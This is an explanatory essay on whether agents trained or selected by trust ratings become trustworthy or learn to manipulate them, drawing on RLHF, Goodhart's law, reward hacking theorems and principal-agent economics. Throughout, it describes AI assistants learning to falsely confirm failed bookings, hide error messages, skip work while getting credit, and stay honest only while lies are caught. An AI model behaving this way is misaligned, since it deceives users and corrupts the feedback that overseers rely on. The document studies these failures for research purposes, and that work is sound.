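# Do agents rewarded by trust ratings become trustworthy, or learn to manipulate the ratings?

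## Trust, trustworthiness and what a rating measures

A trust rating is a recorded judgement of how much people trust or approve of an agent. Examples include star scores for sellers, a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, complaint rates and questionnaire answers. Online marketplaces use such ratings to rank sellers, and AI companies use them to train chatbots. These companies hope that agents will raise their scores by becoming more trustworthy. But because ratings are imperfect measurements, agents can also raise their scores by manipulating the raters or what the raters see. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have studied when each happens.

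*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, trains language models in several settings, including one where a traveller asks an AI assistant to book a flight to New York. The assistant sends the request to a booking tool that the traveller can't see, and the tool returns an error, so the traveller has no seat. The traveller reads the assistant's reply and presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company behind the assistant uses these ratings to adjust the assistant's future behaviour. Admitting the error will probably earn a thumbs-down, while falsely confirming the booking will probably earn a thumbs-up, and the traveller may learn the truth only at the airport.

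### An attitude and a property

The thumbs-up records the traveller's attitude towards the booking assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude that one party has towards another, and trustworthiness as a property of the other party. Ideally the two go together, but they don't have to. The entry names two clear conditions for trustworthiness, competence and willingness. A trustworthy booking assistant is able to get the seat and willing to tell the traveller when it has failed to.

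For the study of ratings, trustworthiness must mean that an agent is honest and reliable towards those who depend on it, including where they cannot check. That last condition matters most, because a traveller who could watch every exchange between the assistant and the booking tool would hardly need to trust the assistant.

In *Facebook's Trust Rankings Can't Be Trusted*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted that a record of people's attitudes can be evidence of trustworthiness. Facebook had begun to give its users secret reputation scores based on how trustworthy other users thought they were. O'Neill replied that people often misjudge one another, as did the investors who thought Bernie Madoff trustworthy and lost their savings to him. She allowed an exception for standardised goods and services, such as hotel chains, if the raters are a diverse and representative group who have used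 the product and report their experience of it. The booking case doesn't meet the condition about experience, because the traveller rates the reply before finding out whether they have a seat and can report only how the reply struck them. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness*, O'Neill argued that anyone who wants to place trust well should look for evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. She thought that data on attitudes mainly help those who want to influence the people who hold them.

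*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) applies the distinction to AI and defines it causally. Trust in a system is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. The paper's example of unwarranted trust is a user who believes a system's predictions because the interface looks expensive. That user's trust would stay the same if the predictions got worse. Likewise, if an engineer secretly broke the booking assistant's tool so that twice as many bookings failed, and the share of thumbs-ups did not change, that share would not be measuring whether people got their flights.

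### How a rating becomes a reward

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to turn ratings into behaviour. A program produces an output and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal settings to make high-reward outputs more likely. Nobody knows how to write "was trustworthy" as a formula, so developers use a proxy reward, a measurable signal such as a thumbs-up that stands in for the quality they want.

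In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the signal comes from people's judgements of a model's answers. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe a simple version in which a person compares two courses of action, A and B, and picks the better one. The standard assumption is that the person picks A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

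where G is the total value of a course of action to the person and β measures how consistently the person picks the more valuable one. With β at 1 and A worth two units more than B, the person picks A about 88% of the time. Given enough choices, a developer can run the formula backwards and work out G. The usual tool for this is a reward model, a second program that learns from people's judgements to predict the score they would give. As *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) recounts, many projects then use such a model as the reward itself, which spares people from judging every answer.

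The formula assumes that the person sees everything that matters. If so, the comparisons determine G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Lang and colleagues point out that people who see only part of what happened judge by what they believe happened. Standard RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to them, and in the booking case a convincing false confirmation looks as good as a real one.

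Ratings also shape agents that nobody trains. A reputation system combines many ratings into a public score, such as an average star rating, which others use to decide whom to deal with. If travellers choose among twenty booking assistants by public score, the low scorers lose customers and drop out of the market. A human travel agent who reads the reviews can deliberately change how they work. In both cases, behaviour shifts towards whatever raises the score.

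To see where it has drifted, an investigator needs a ground-truth measure, which is an independent measurement of what the agent did that nobody uses to reward the agent. The airline's passenger list would work here. Comparing it with the ratings also gives the raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong or dishonest outputs that they accept as good.

### Noise, constant bias and influence

Some of the gap between thumbs-ups and the passenger list is random noise. A traveller hits the wrong button, or has had a bad morning. These errors have no consistent direction, so their effect on the average shrinks as ratings accumulate. If 78% of all travellers would approve of an assistant, a sample of 100 ratings will typically be off by about four percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by less than half a point. According to *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), most methods for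 learning from human feedback wrongly assume that people err only in this way.

Raters can also share a constant bias. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a tendency to give more positive than negative ratings. Suppose travellers give every reply eight points more than it deserves. Anyone who reads the score as an absolute figure will be misled, but the ranking of assistants and the direction of training stay correct, because honest and dishonest replies gain the same eight points. The company can measure the bias by collecting ratings on cases where it already knows the right answer.

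Errors in ratings are a problem when the agent can influence them. When a booking fails, the traveller's judgement of what happened will be accurate if the assistant admits the failure, but badly wrong if it claims success. Collecting more ratings does not help, because travellers who cannot see the booking tool will all make the same mistake.

Some human weaknesses both bias ratings constantly and give an assistant a way to influence them. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* also lists a preference for long or expert-sounding answers. That preference may be stable across raters, but an assistant can still raise its ratings by making its replies longer or more expert-sounding. Williams and colleagues give further reasons why feedback goes wrong: people like to hear their views confirmed, they rate before the consequences arrive, they do not see or understand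 everything a chatbot does, and a few misrate on purpose to steer it. No traveller can see what happens in the booking tool, but susceptibility to flattery varies from person to person. A user is gameable if harmful or deceptive behaviour can lead them to give a good rating.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies carries the name of Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. In its popular form, the law is that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants, which the booking case can illustrate:

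- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, so the top-rated assistant is on average less good than its score suggests.
- Extremal: a very high score can lie in a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when middling scores track completed bookings but near-perfect ones come from assistants that never mention a problem.
- Causal: the party in charge breaks the link by its own intervention, as when the company shows the rating buttons only to travellers whose bookings went through.
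- Adversarial: an agent with different goals breaks the link, as when the assistant reports a booking that does not exist.

The regressional variant can occur without anyone misbehaving. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G is the goal. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, an assistant that scores ten points above average can be expected to be only five points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

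*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post criticizing an earlier version of the scheme, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional variant does not feel like what the original law was about. Both complaints have some force for trust ratings. Picking a mediocre assistant because it had a lucky month is a very different failure from teaching an assistant to lie, and more data largely fixes the first but does nothing about the second.

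Within the adversarial variant, though, Manheim and Garrabrant describe a pattern that closely fits the booking case. They call it the cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. The breeders needed no prior quarrel with the authorities, because the reward itself gave them a reason to breed cobras. Similarly, a thumbs-up can favour false confirmations in an assistant that began with no tendency to give them. The amount of harm varies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does damage.

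### What a rising score can hide

Suppose the booking assistant's rating has gone up. One possibility is robust trustworthiness, where the assistant gets more travellers their seats and reports the remaining failures, even when no one could catch it hiding them. Another is conditional honesty, where the assistant is honest only while dishonesty would reduce its rating, sales or reward. The third is rating manipulation, where the assistant raises its expected rating without becoming more trustworthy, by influencing the raters, the record or what the raters can see.

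Invented figures show how similar these can look. Suppose the booking tool fails for 20 of every 100 travellers, and that 90% of travellers press thumbs-up when told their flight is booked, compared with 30% when told the booking failed.

| The assistant's behaviour | Seats obtained | Failures admitted | False confirmations | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, original tool | 80 | 20 | 0 | 78% |
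| Honest, improved tool | 90 | 10 | 0 | 84% |
| Lies about half the failures, original tool | 80 | 10 | 10 | 84% |
| Lies about every failure, improved tool | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% |

An agent makes exactly the same gain by halving its failures as by lying about half of them, so a company that looks only at the last column cannot tell which the agent did.

Conditional honesty is even harder to detect. Suppose the airline emails every traveller the true result before the rating buttons appear, and travellers who catch a lie always press thumbs-down, so lying no longer improves the rating. With the improved tool, a conditionally honest assistant and a robustly trustworthy one then behave identically. Both score 84%, and the passenger list cannot distinguish them either. If the emails stop, the robustly trustworthy assistant behaves as before, but the other stops being honest, which moves it to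 the bottom row of the table and raises its rating to 90%.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent of this second sort was ever trustworthy. On Russell Hardin's account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trustworthy people look after the interests of those who trust them because they themselves gain from keeping the relationship going. Critics reply that such people may be merely reliable, like an employer who treats the women on his staff well only so that he can go on daydreaming about them. We don't need to settle the question of motive to study ratings, because we can test whether an agent's honesty outlasts the incentive by removing the incentive and observing how the agent behaves.

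Rating manipulation also does not require conscious intent. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training, and that it has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. Training can reinforce a behaviour without any such planning. During training the assistant produces many slightly different replies to failed bookings, and some happen to leave out the error. Those replies collect more thumbs-ups, the algorithm makes them more likely, and after enough rounds false confirmations become routine. An incentive does not guarantee this result, since training may be too short or the data too limited for the system to learn the behaviour. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for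 what their systems do, even when the systems lack intent.

Because the definition leaves out intent, it is broad. An assistant that reports a failed booking in a warmer tone may get better ratings without being any more reliable, and that is also manipulation under this definition, though few people would mind it. Manipulation matters when the higher rating leads someone to rely on the agent where they should not, as with the traveller who packs for New York without a seat on the plane.

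## Which rating errors an optimiser can exploit

An optimiser is any process that pushes behaviour towards higher scores, such as a training algorithm or a crowd of customers who always pick the top-rated assistant. Whether this also makes agents more trustworthy depends on the pattern of errors in the ratings. Some patterns only slow improvement, while others give higher scores to less trustworthy behaviour.

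### Random flips

Suppose an assistant can handle a request well or badly, and that fully informed travellers would press thumbs-up for 80% of the well-handled requests and 40% of the badly handled ones. Now let every rating flip with probability q, from up to down or from down to up. Behaviour that deserves approval with probability a then receives it with probability a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q, which simplifies to q + (1 − 2q)a. The leading q is the same for good and bad handling, so it cancels when we compare them:

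expected advantage in ratings = (1 − 2q) × true advantage

When 20% of ratings are flipped (q = 0.2), good handling gets 68% approval and bad handling 44%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. Good handling still gets the higher approval rate as long as q is below 1/2, but a company needs more ratings to detect the smaller gap, roughly four times as many if the gap is half as large. It needs nearly three times as many ratings at q = 0.2 as it would without flips, and about a hundred times as many at q = 0.45.

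Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for raters who compare courses of action. Even if random noise affects everything the raters see, enough comparisons reveal what they value, as long as they draw correct inferences from what they see and the noise does not make different courses of action look the same on average.

This result depends on the errors falling evenly. In the earlier booking example, an honest assistant fails 20 travellers in every 100 and tells them so. If fully informed travellers would approve of every completed booking and every honest admission, then 22 of the 100 ratings are wrong: 8 from the 80 travellers who have seats, and 14 from the 20 who don't. If those errors fell evenly, q would be 0.22 and honesty would keep 56% of its advantage. Instead they cluster on the failed bookings, where a lie gets 90% approval and an admission gets 30%. The company therefore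 learns little from a low overall error rate about whether lying gets better ratings.

### Selecting the top scorers

Customers who choose among agents by rating also choose partly by luck. Let T be an agent's trustworthiness and R its rating, with R = T + noise. If T follows a bell curve with variance 1 and the noise follows an independent bell curve with variance s², then

expected T given R = R / (1 + s²)

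where R and T both count from the average. At s = 1, half of any rating advantage is real, as in the earlier example of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. At s = 2 only a fifth is real. The real part never turns negative, though, so tougher selection keeps improving the outcome. At s = 1, a customer who picks the top-rated of 100 assistants gets one that is on average 1.8 standard deviations more trustworthy than the typical assistant. Picking from 10,000 raises that to 2.7.

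The bell curve matters here because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that ratings are exact, except that one agent in a thousand, whatever its trustworthiness, has found a trick that adds ten points. One point is one standard deviation of trustworthiness. A customer who accepts only agents above some minimum rating then gets the following:

| Minimum rating | Share of accepted agents using the trick | Average trustworthiness of accepted agents |
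|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.1 |

Demanding a higher rating helps at first. But agents who deserve a 4 are much rarer than agents who get one through the trick, so a customer who insists on a 4 almost always gets an agent of ordinary trustworthiness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the same effect in AI training, where an error that is rare in the original model can become common just because training keeps high-scoring outputs.

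If the bar were far above ten, the average would recover, because everyone who passed would be using the same trick and would differ only in trustworthiness. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors for which there is always a bigger trick. It calls an error heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose such an error is independent of true quality and meets a slightly stronger technical version of the heavy-tail condition, and true quality has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as the bar rises without limit, the average quality of whatever passes falls back to the population average. If the error is independent and its tail falls faster than any exponential, average quality instead rises without limit, provided quality has no ceiling.

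As a safeguard in RLHF, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. A model can answer almost exactly as before but, very rarely, produce an output with an enormous score. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while the divergence stays close to zero and true quality does not improve.

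The proof shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence. Bounded ratings also rule out the effect in its strict form. A thumbs-up counts as one or zero, so its error can't exceed one, although a reward model trained on thumbs-ups may have no such ceiling. The researchers examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but using it in 1% of replies would have caused a large divergence and raised the average score by two or three hundredths of a point.

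Light-tailed rating errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this independence holds in practice. They describe ratings that are right on average at every level of quality but vary only for agents of middling quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling agents with lucky errors, and raising the required score still selects middling agents. This could happen in a travel market if mediocre assistants' ratings depended on charm while excellent and terrible assistants were rated accurately. They suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains why true quality fell during training in earlier experiments, even though reward models appear light-tailed.

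### Failures that raters do not see

The booking assistant's errors depend on its own behaviour, and a small calculation shows when they make lying profitable. Let G be what a lie earns if nobody notices it, L what it costs if somebody does, p the probability that somebody does, and h what an honest admission earns. Lying pays when

(1 − p)G − pL > h

With G = L = 1 and h = 0, the left side is 1 − 2p, so lying pays whenever fewer than half of all lies come to light. In general the break-even detection rate is (G − h)/(G + L). If an admission earns 0.5 instead of nothing, the company needs to catch only a quarter of lies. If it keeps h at zero but makes a detected lie cost nine times what a successful one earns, it needs to catch a tenth. (The calculation leaves out the cost of effort and the value of future business, which economic models of reputation add.)

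Better checking may therefore achieve little until it crosses the threshold. If a company goes from catching 10% of lies to catching 40%, the average gain in reward from a lie falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but an algorithm that keeps optimising for reward still favours lying.

The average detection rate can also mislead. Suppose travellers catch 60% of lies on average, so that lying about every failure loses an average of 0.2 per lie. If they would catch 90% of lies about hotel bookings but only 30% of lies about refunds, and failures are split equally between the two, the best policy is to admit the hotel failures and lie about the refunds, which gains an average of 0.4 per lie. An assistant that can tell the cases apart will look as if it has learned to admit its mistakes, but it will admit only the kinds that travellers are likely to catch.

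Lang and colleagues treat hidden failures more generally. The overestimation error of a course of action is the amount by which the value that raters believe it had exceeds its real value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which the believed value falls short. Both are zero when the belief is right. The paper uses them to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference agent:

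- Deceptive inflation: the agent looks better to raters than the reference agent does, and its average overestimation error is larger.
- Overjustification: the agent has a smaller average underestimation error than the reference agent but delivers less real value, because it spends too much on making its good work visible.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, so the adviser is better informed but they never discuss what to do next.

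Their main theorem compares an agent that is the best possible according to the ratings but not in reality with one that is the best in reality but not according to the ratings. The first agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. This follows because apparent value equals real value plus overestimation minus underestimation. The first agent has more apparent value and less real value, so its overestimation must be larger or its underestimation smaller. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the raters see.

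In simulations with artificial raters, an agent had to install two pieces of software and could suppress error messages. If the second installation did not appear in the log, the rater was unsure whether the agent had hidden a failure or never tried to install the software. Raters who underestimated the chance of a hidden failure trained the agent to suppress error messages.

In another version, the log showed no output when an installation succeeded. When the rater was 90% confident that no output meant success, the agent skipped the installation and still got credit for it, which is deceptive inflation. When the rater was only 10% confident, the agent did the work but produced a long log that the rater did not want to read, which is overjustification.

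To correct for what raters cannot see, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact description of the raters' beliefs, which real companies do not have. In three of four settings, the agent then found the best behaviour, which standard RLHF had missed, although the paper attributes one of these successes to luck. The fourth failed because the ratings contained no information to distinguish a clean success from a success with the error messages switched off.

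The theorem is about the best-rated behaviour given unlimited comparisons, so it does not predict how close a real training run will get to that behaviour. The paper also excludes agents that tell people directly how things turned out, so the theorem covers the booking assistant only if we count its reply as part of the situation the traveller observes.

### When a proxy is hackable

A developer might hope to find a proxy that is imperfect but safe, in the sense that raising it never makes things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such proxies exist. They work with policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy and a true reward are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

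proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

where each term is the policy's average total reward. Switching from π to π′ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a set of rooms with a higher reward is never worth less to the owner than a set with a lower one. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic gets a higher reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two more.

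This example counts only policies that definitely clean a room or definitely leave it. Exploitable rating errors are much harder to rule out when policies can also act at random. Suppose that after a failed booking the assistant can find another flight, admit the failure or say nothing. These are worth 3, 2 and 0 to the traveller and earn ratings of 3, 1 and 0, so the ratings put all three in the right order. But an assistant that finds another flight half the time and says nothing otherwise gets an average rating of 1.5, higher than the 1 for always admitting the failure, even though its average value to travellers is only 1.5 and the admission is worth 2.

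Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the set contains all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The theorem applies to any set that contains a small continuous region of policies, so it does not help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones.

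For any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, however, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, for instance by scoring two of them as equal when one is better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original proof needs the extra condition that the policies do not all lie on a single line, as they would if each were a mixture of the same two behaviours. It also derives the impossibility result for continuous sets from a more general theorem that also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world.

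Customers choosing among twenty fixed booking assistants have a finite set of options, while a company that trains an assistant by small adjustments searches a continuous set. This is some reason to expect more trouble from training than from choosing. But the result for finite sets shows only that some safe proxy exists, and star ratings may not be a safe one.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would ever reach either policy. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we cannot tell from hackability whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic. The theorem implies that trust ratings are almost certainly hackable, but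 not that optimising them will do damage.

The result of training also depends on how the assistant behaves at the start. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a rating error that does harm even though the best behaviour still scores highest. Suppose a booking assistant often replies to failures with "your request is being processed", and raters score this above the assistant's current average but below an honest admission. If the evasive reply is more common than the admission when training starts, training can stall around the evasive reply for a long time. The company would see the ratings level off and might conclude that the assistant could not improve further.

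### Stopping early and staying close

If ratings are hackable but useful at first, a developer could stop optimising them before they stop being useful. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain where that point is. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction, and training moves the policy's point as far as it can in that direction.

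If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is below 90 degrees, a run that starts inside the solid raises both rewards at first. When the run reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. For the booking assistant, a face might be the limit on how well the booking tool can work. Before the run reaches that limit, some of the gain in ratings can come from extra seats. After that, only false confirmations raise the ratings further. A harmful turn is less likely when the angle is smaller and more likely when training is longer.

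Karwowski and colleagues tested how often true reward rises and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with pairs of true and proxy rewards at varying angles, and saw this pattern in 19.3% of the experiments. The rewards were randomly generated, so this rate may not apply to trust ratings, which are not random proxies, especially if an assistant can influence its raters, which is not possible in a grid.

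The geometry also yields a stopping rule. If the developer knows that the angle is at most θ, training stops once the gain in proxy reward, per unit of change in the policy, falls below sin(θ) times the steepest possible gain. With θ at 30 degrees, the developer stops when ratings are improving at half their initial rate. This prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because the rule has to be safe for every true reward within θ of the proxy. If the real angle is larger than θ, the protection can fail completely. Estimating the angle requires a ground-truth measure, which a company could get by checking some bookings against the passenger list.

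*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy relative to a base policy, which is the behaviour the developer starts with before optimising. A proxy is a reward that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. It is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times under normal driving. But automated cars trained to maximise it learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

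This definition ignores harmless misrankings and sets a clear threshold for damage. It also leads to a remedy, which is to maximise

proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

where r is the correlation, σ is the spread of the proxy under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the situations and actions that the base policy produces. A weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the total rises above its value for the base policy, true reward has risen too. The usual RLHF penalty compares only the probabilities of individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step kept those probabilities similar while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

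The table shows the median true reward in four of their settings, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
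| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

The results show each penalty at its best strength, which a developer who cannot measure true reward would struggle to find. In the chatbot setting, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and the researchers found that enough optimisation could hack it too. Even so, the penalties prevented a collapse in every setting. Later papers build on the same definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxies are not hackable in this sense, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

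For trust ratings, the method's weak point is the base policy. Suppose a seat is worth 1 to the traveller, an admitted failure 0 and a false confirmation −1, and that the base assistant fails on 20 of every 100 bookings and falsely confirms 10 of them. The proxy is the approval rate for each kind of reply, 90% for a confirmation and 30% for an admission. Its correlation with true value is about 0.36, because most confirmations are real. Lying about every failure would raise approval from 84% to 90% and lower the average value from 0.7 to 0.6, so the proxy is hackable. The penalty for that change is 7.5 points, more than the 6 points gained, and the penalty also exceeds the gain for any smaller increase in lying. The method therefore stops the assistant from lying more. But becoming more honest would lower approval and also incur a penalty, so the assistant keeps lying about half of its failures.

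An honest base policy produces only real confirmations and admitted failures. Approval and value are perfectly correlated across these, so the formula sets the penalty's weight to zero. But the proof covers only policies limited to actions the base policy sometimes takes, so it does not apply to an assistant that starts to lie. The company cannot learn how travellers would rate lies by collecting more ratings of an honest assistant.

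## When manipulating a reputation costs less than earning it

The earlier break-even calculation for lies left out the effort an agent must make and the value of its future business. Economists have studied both for decades, mostly in employees and sellers. In their models, an agent manipulates its rating when doing so gains points with little effort, and cheats when the immediate gain outweighs the business it could lose.

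### Two ways to gain a point

Suppose an agent can put real effort e into serving travellers and manipulation m into impressing them. Its rating is

rating = e + b·m + noise

where b is the number of points that a unit of manipulation adds. Real effort costs the agent e²/2 and manipulation costs m²/(2g), so each extra unit costs more than the last, and a larger g makes manipulation cheaper. The agent earns w per rating point. Since the noise averages zero, the agent maximises

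w(e + b·m) − e²/2 − m²/(2g)

The agent adds real effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns, so e = w. The same comparison for manipulation gives m = g·b·w. The rating therefore rises by w(1 + g·b²), and manipulation accounts for g·b²/(1 + g·b²) of that increase. With b = 1, this share is 20% when g = 0.25 and 80% when g = 4. The share doesn't depend on w, so a company that pays more for ratings increases real effort and manipulation in the same proportion.

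The costs are time and trouble for a human travel agent, but for a trained model they can stand for how far training must move its behaviour to get each effect.

In this model, manipulation adds to real effort, which equals w however easy manipulation is. A booking assistant can therefore inflate its rating and still serve travellers better than before. If each unit of manipulation harms travellers by h, their net gain is w(1 − g·b·h). With b = 1, a stronger reward leaves them worse off if h exceeds 0.25 when g = 4, or if h exceeds 4 when g = 0.25.

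Even harmless manipulation wastes effort, so a company that counts this waste should reward ratings less. If real effort is worth 1 per unit, the total benefit after costs is highest at w = 1/(1 + g·b²), which is 0.8 when g = 0.25 and 0.2 when g = 4.

Random noise weakens the best reward in a similar way if the agent dislikes risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study employees whose pay depends on imperfect measurements. Adding their cost of risk to the two-effort model gives

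w = 1/(1 + g·b² + r·σ²)

where r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark that, with a suitable cost of manipulation, the best reward comes out exactly as it would with random error. Collecting more ratings, though, reduces only the random error.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective generally gives imperfect incentives, even to an agent who doesn't mind risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. We can picture distortion as the angle between what the company wants and what the rating rewards. If we measure manipulation in units that cost the agent as much as units of real effort, the angle in the two-effort model is about 27 degrees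 at g = 0.25 and 63 degrees at g = 4.

### When manipulation displaces real work

Suppose the agent has a fixed number of hours to divide between real effort and manipulation. If an hour of manipulation adds more to the rating than an hour of service, the agent spends every hour on manipulation. Paying more per rating point doesn't change this, because it raises the return on both activities in the same proportion.

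Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse a similar case in which workers care how much they work in total but not how they divide that work among tasks. They assume that people will do some work for fixed pay and will divide it as the employer asks. Their example is a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these unmeasured qualities, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would lead the contractor to neglect everything else.

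Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss proposals to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

Most jobs fall between fully separate costs and a fixed budget. Suppose the two-effort model has an additional cost of c·e·m, so that manipulation makes real effort more tiring. The agent then chooses

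e = w(1 − c·g·b)/(1 − c²·g)

With b = 1 and g = 4, real effort falls from w at c = 0 to about 0.24w at c = 0.2, and to zero at c = 0.25. Before strengthening a reward for ratings, a company therefore needs to know both how easy manipulation is and whether it competes with real effort.

The company can also make manipulation less attractive without changing the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers can restrict competing activities, or give one worker the easily measured tasks and another the rest. The travel company could reward the assistant for finding seats and have a separate program, with no stake in the ratings, report each result to the traveller.

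Some business practices fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms in which the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents was how hard individual sales were to measure. They also note that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. These patterns suggest that firms weaken incentives when measurement is poor, but we can't tell from them how much manipulation the weaker incentives prevented.

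### Manipulation that fools nobody

Raters who know that agents manipulate can allow for it, but Holmstrom's earlier model of career concerns explains why agents may manipulate anyway. In that model, a manager works hard so that employers will think she is talented. Employers expect the hard work and discount it, so a manager who worked less would look less talented than she is.

The same reasoning applies to manipulation. Suppose trustworthiness T is fixed and raters infer it from a score equal to T + m + noise, where m is the amount of manipulation. As in the earlier bell-curve example, let the noise vary as much as T does, so that raters attribute half of any surprise in the score to T. Each point of estimated trustworthiness is worth 1 to the agent, and manipulation lowers its payoff by m²/8, as it does at g = 4. A unit of manipulation raises the estimate by half a point, so the agent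 chooses m = 2. Raters expect this and subtract 2 from the score, so their estimates are right on average and the agent ends up 0.5 worse off than if it could commit to not manipulating.

The agent can't profitably stop manipulating, though. Raters would still subtract 2, so a newcomer that refused to manipulate would look worse than it is. The raters' estimate would fall by one point, and the agent would save only 0.5.

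The incentive to manipulate ratings weakens as an agent's record grows, because each new rating changes the estimate less. In this example, the first rating has a weight of one half, but once there are 99 ratings, each has a weight of one hundredth. Agents that make a real effort only to impress also try less as their record grows.

Correcting scores for manipulation works less well if agents differ in how easily they can manipulate them. If half the agents inflate their scores by two points and half don't, raters who subtract the average inflation of one point will overrate the first group and underrate the second.

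### Rewarding improvement instead of gaming

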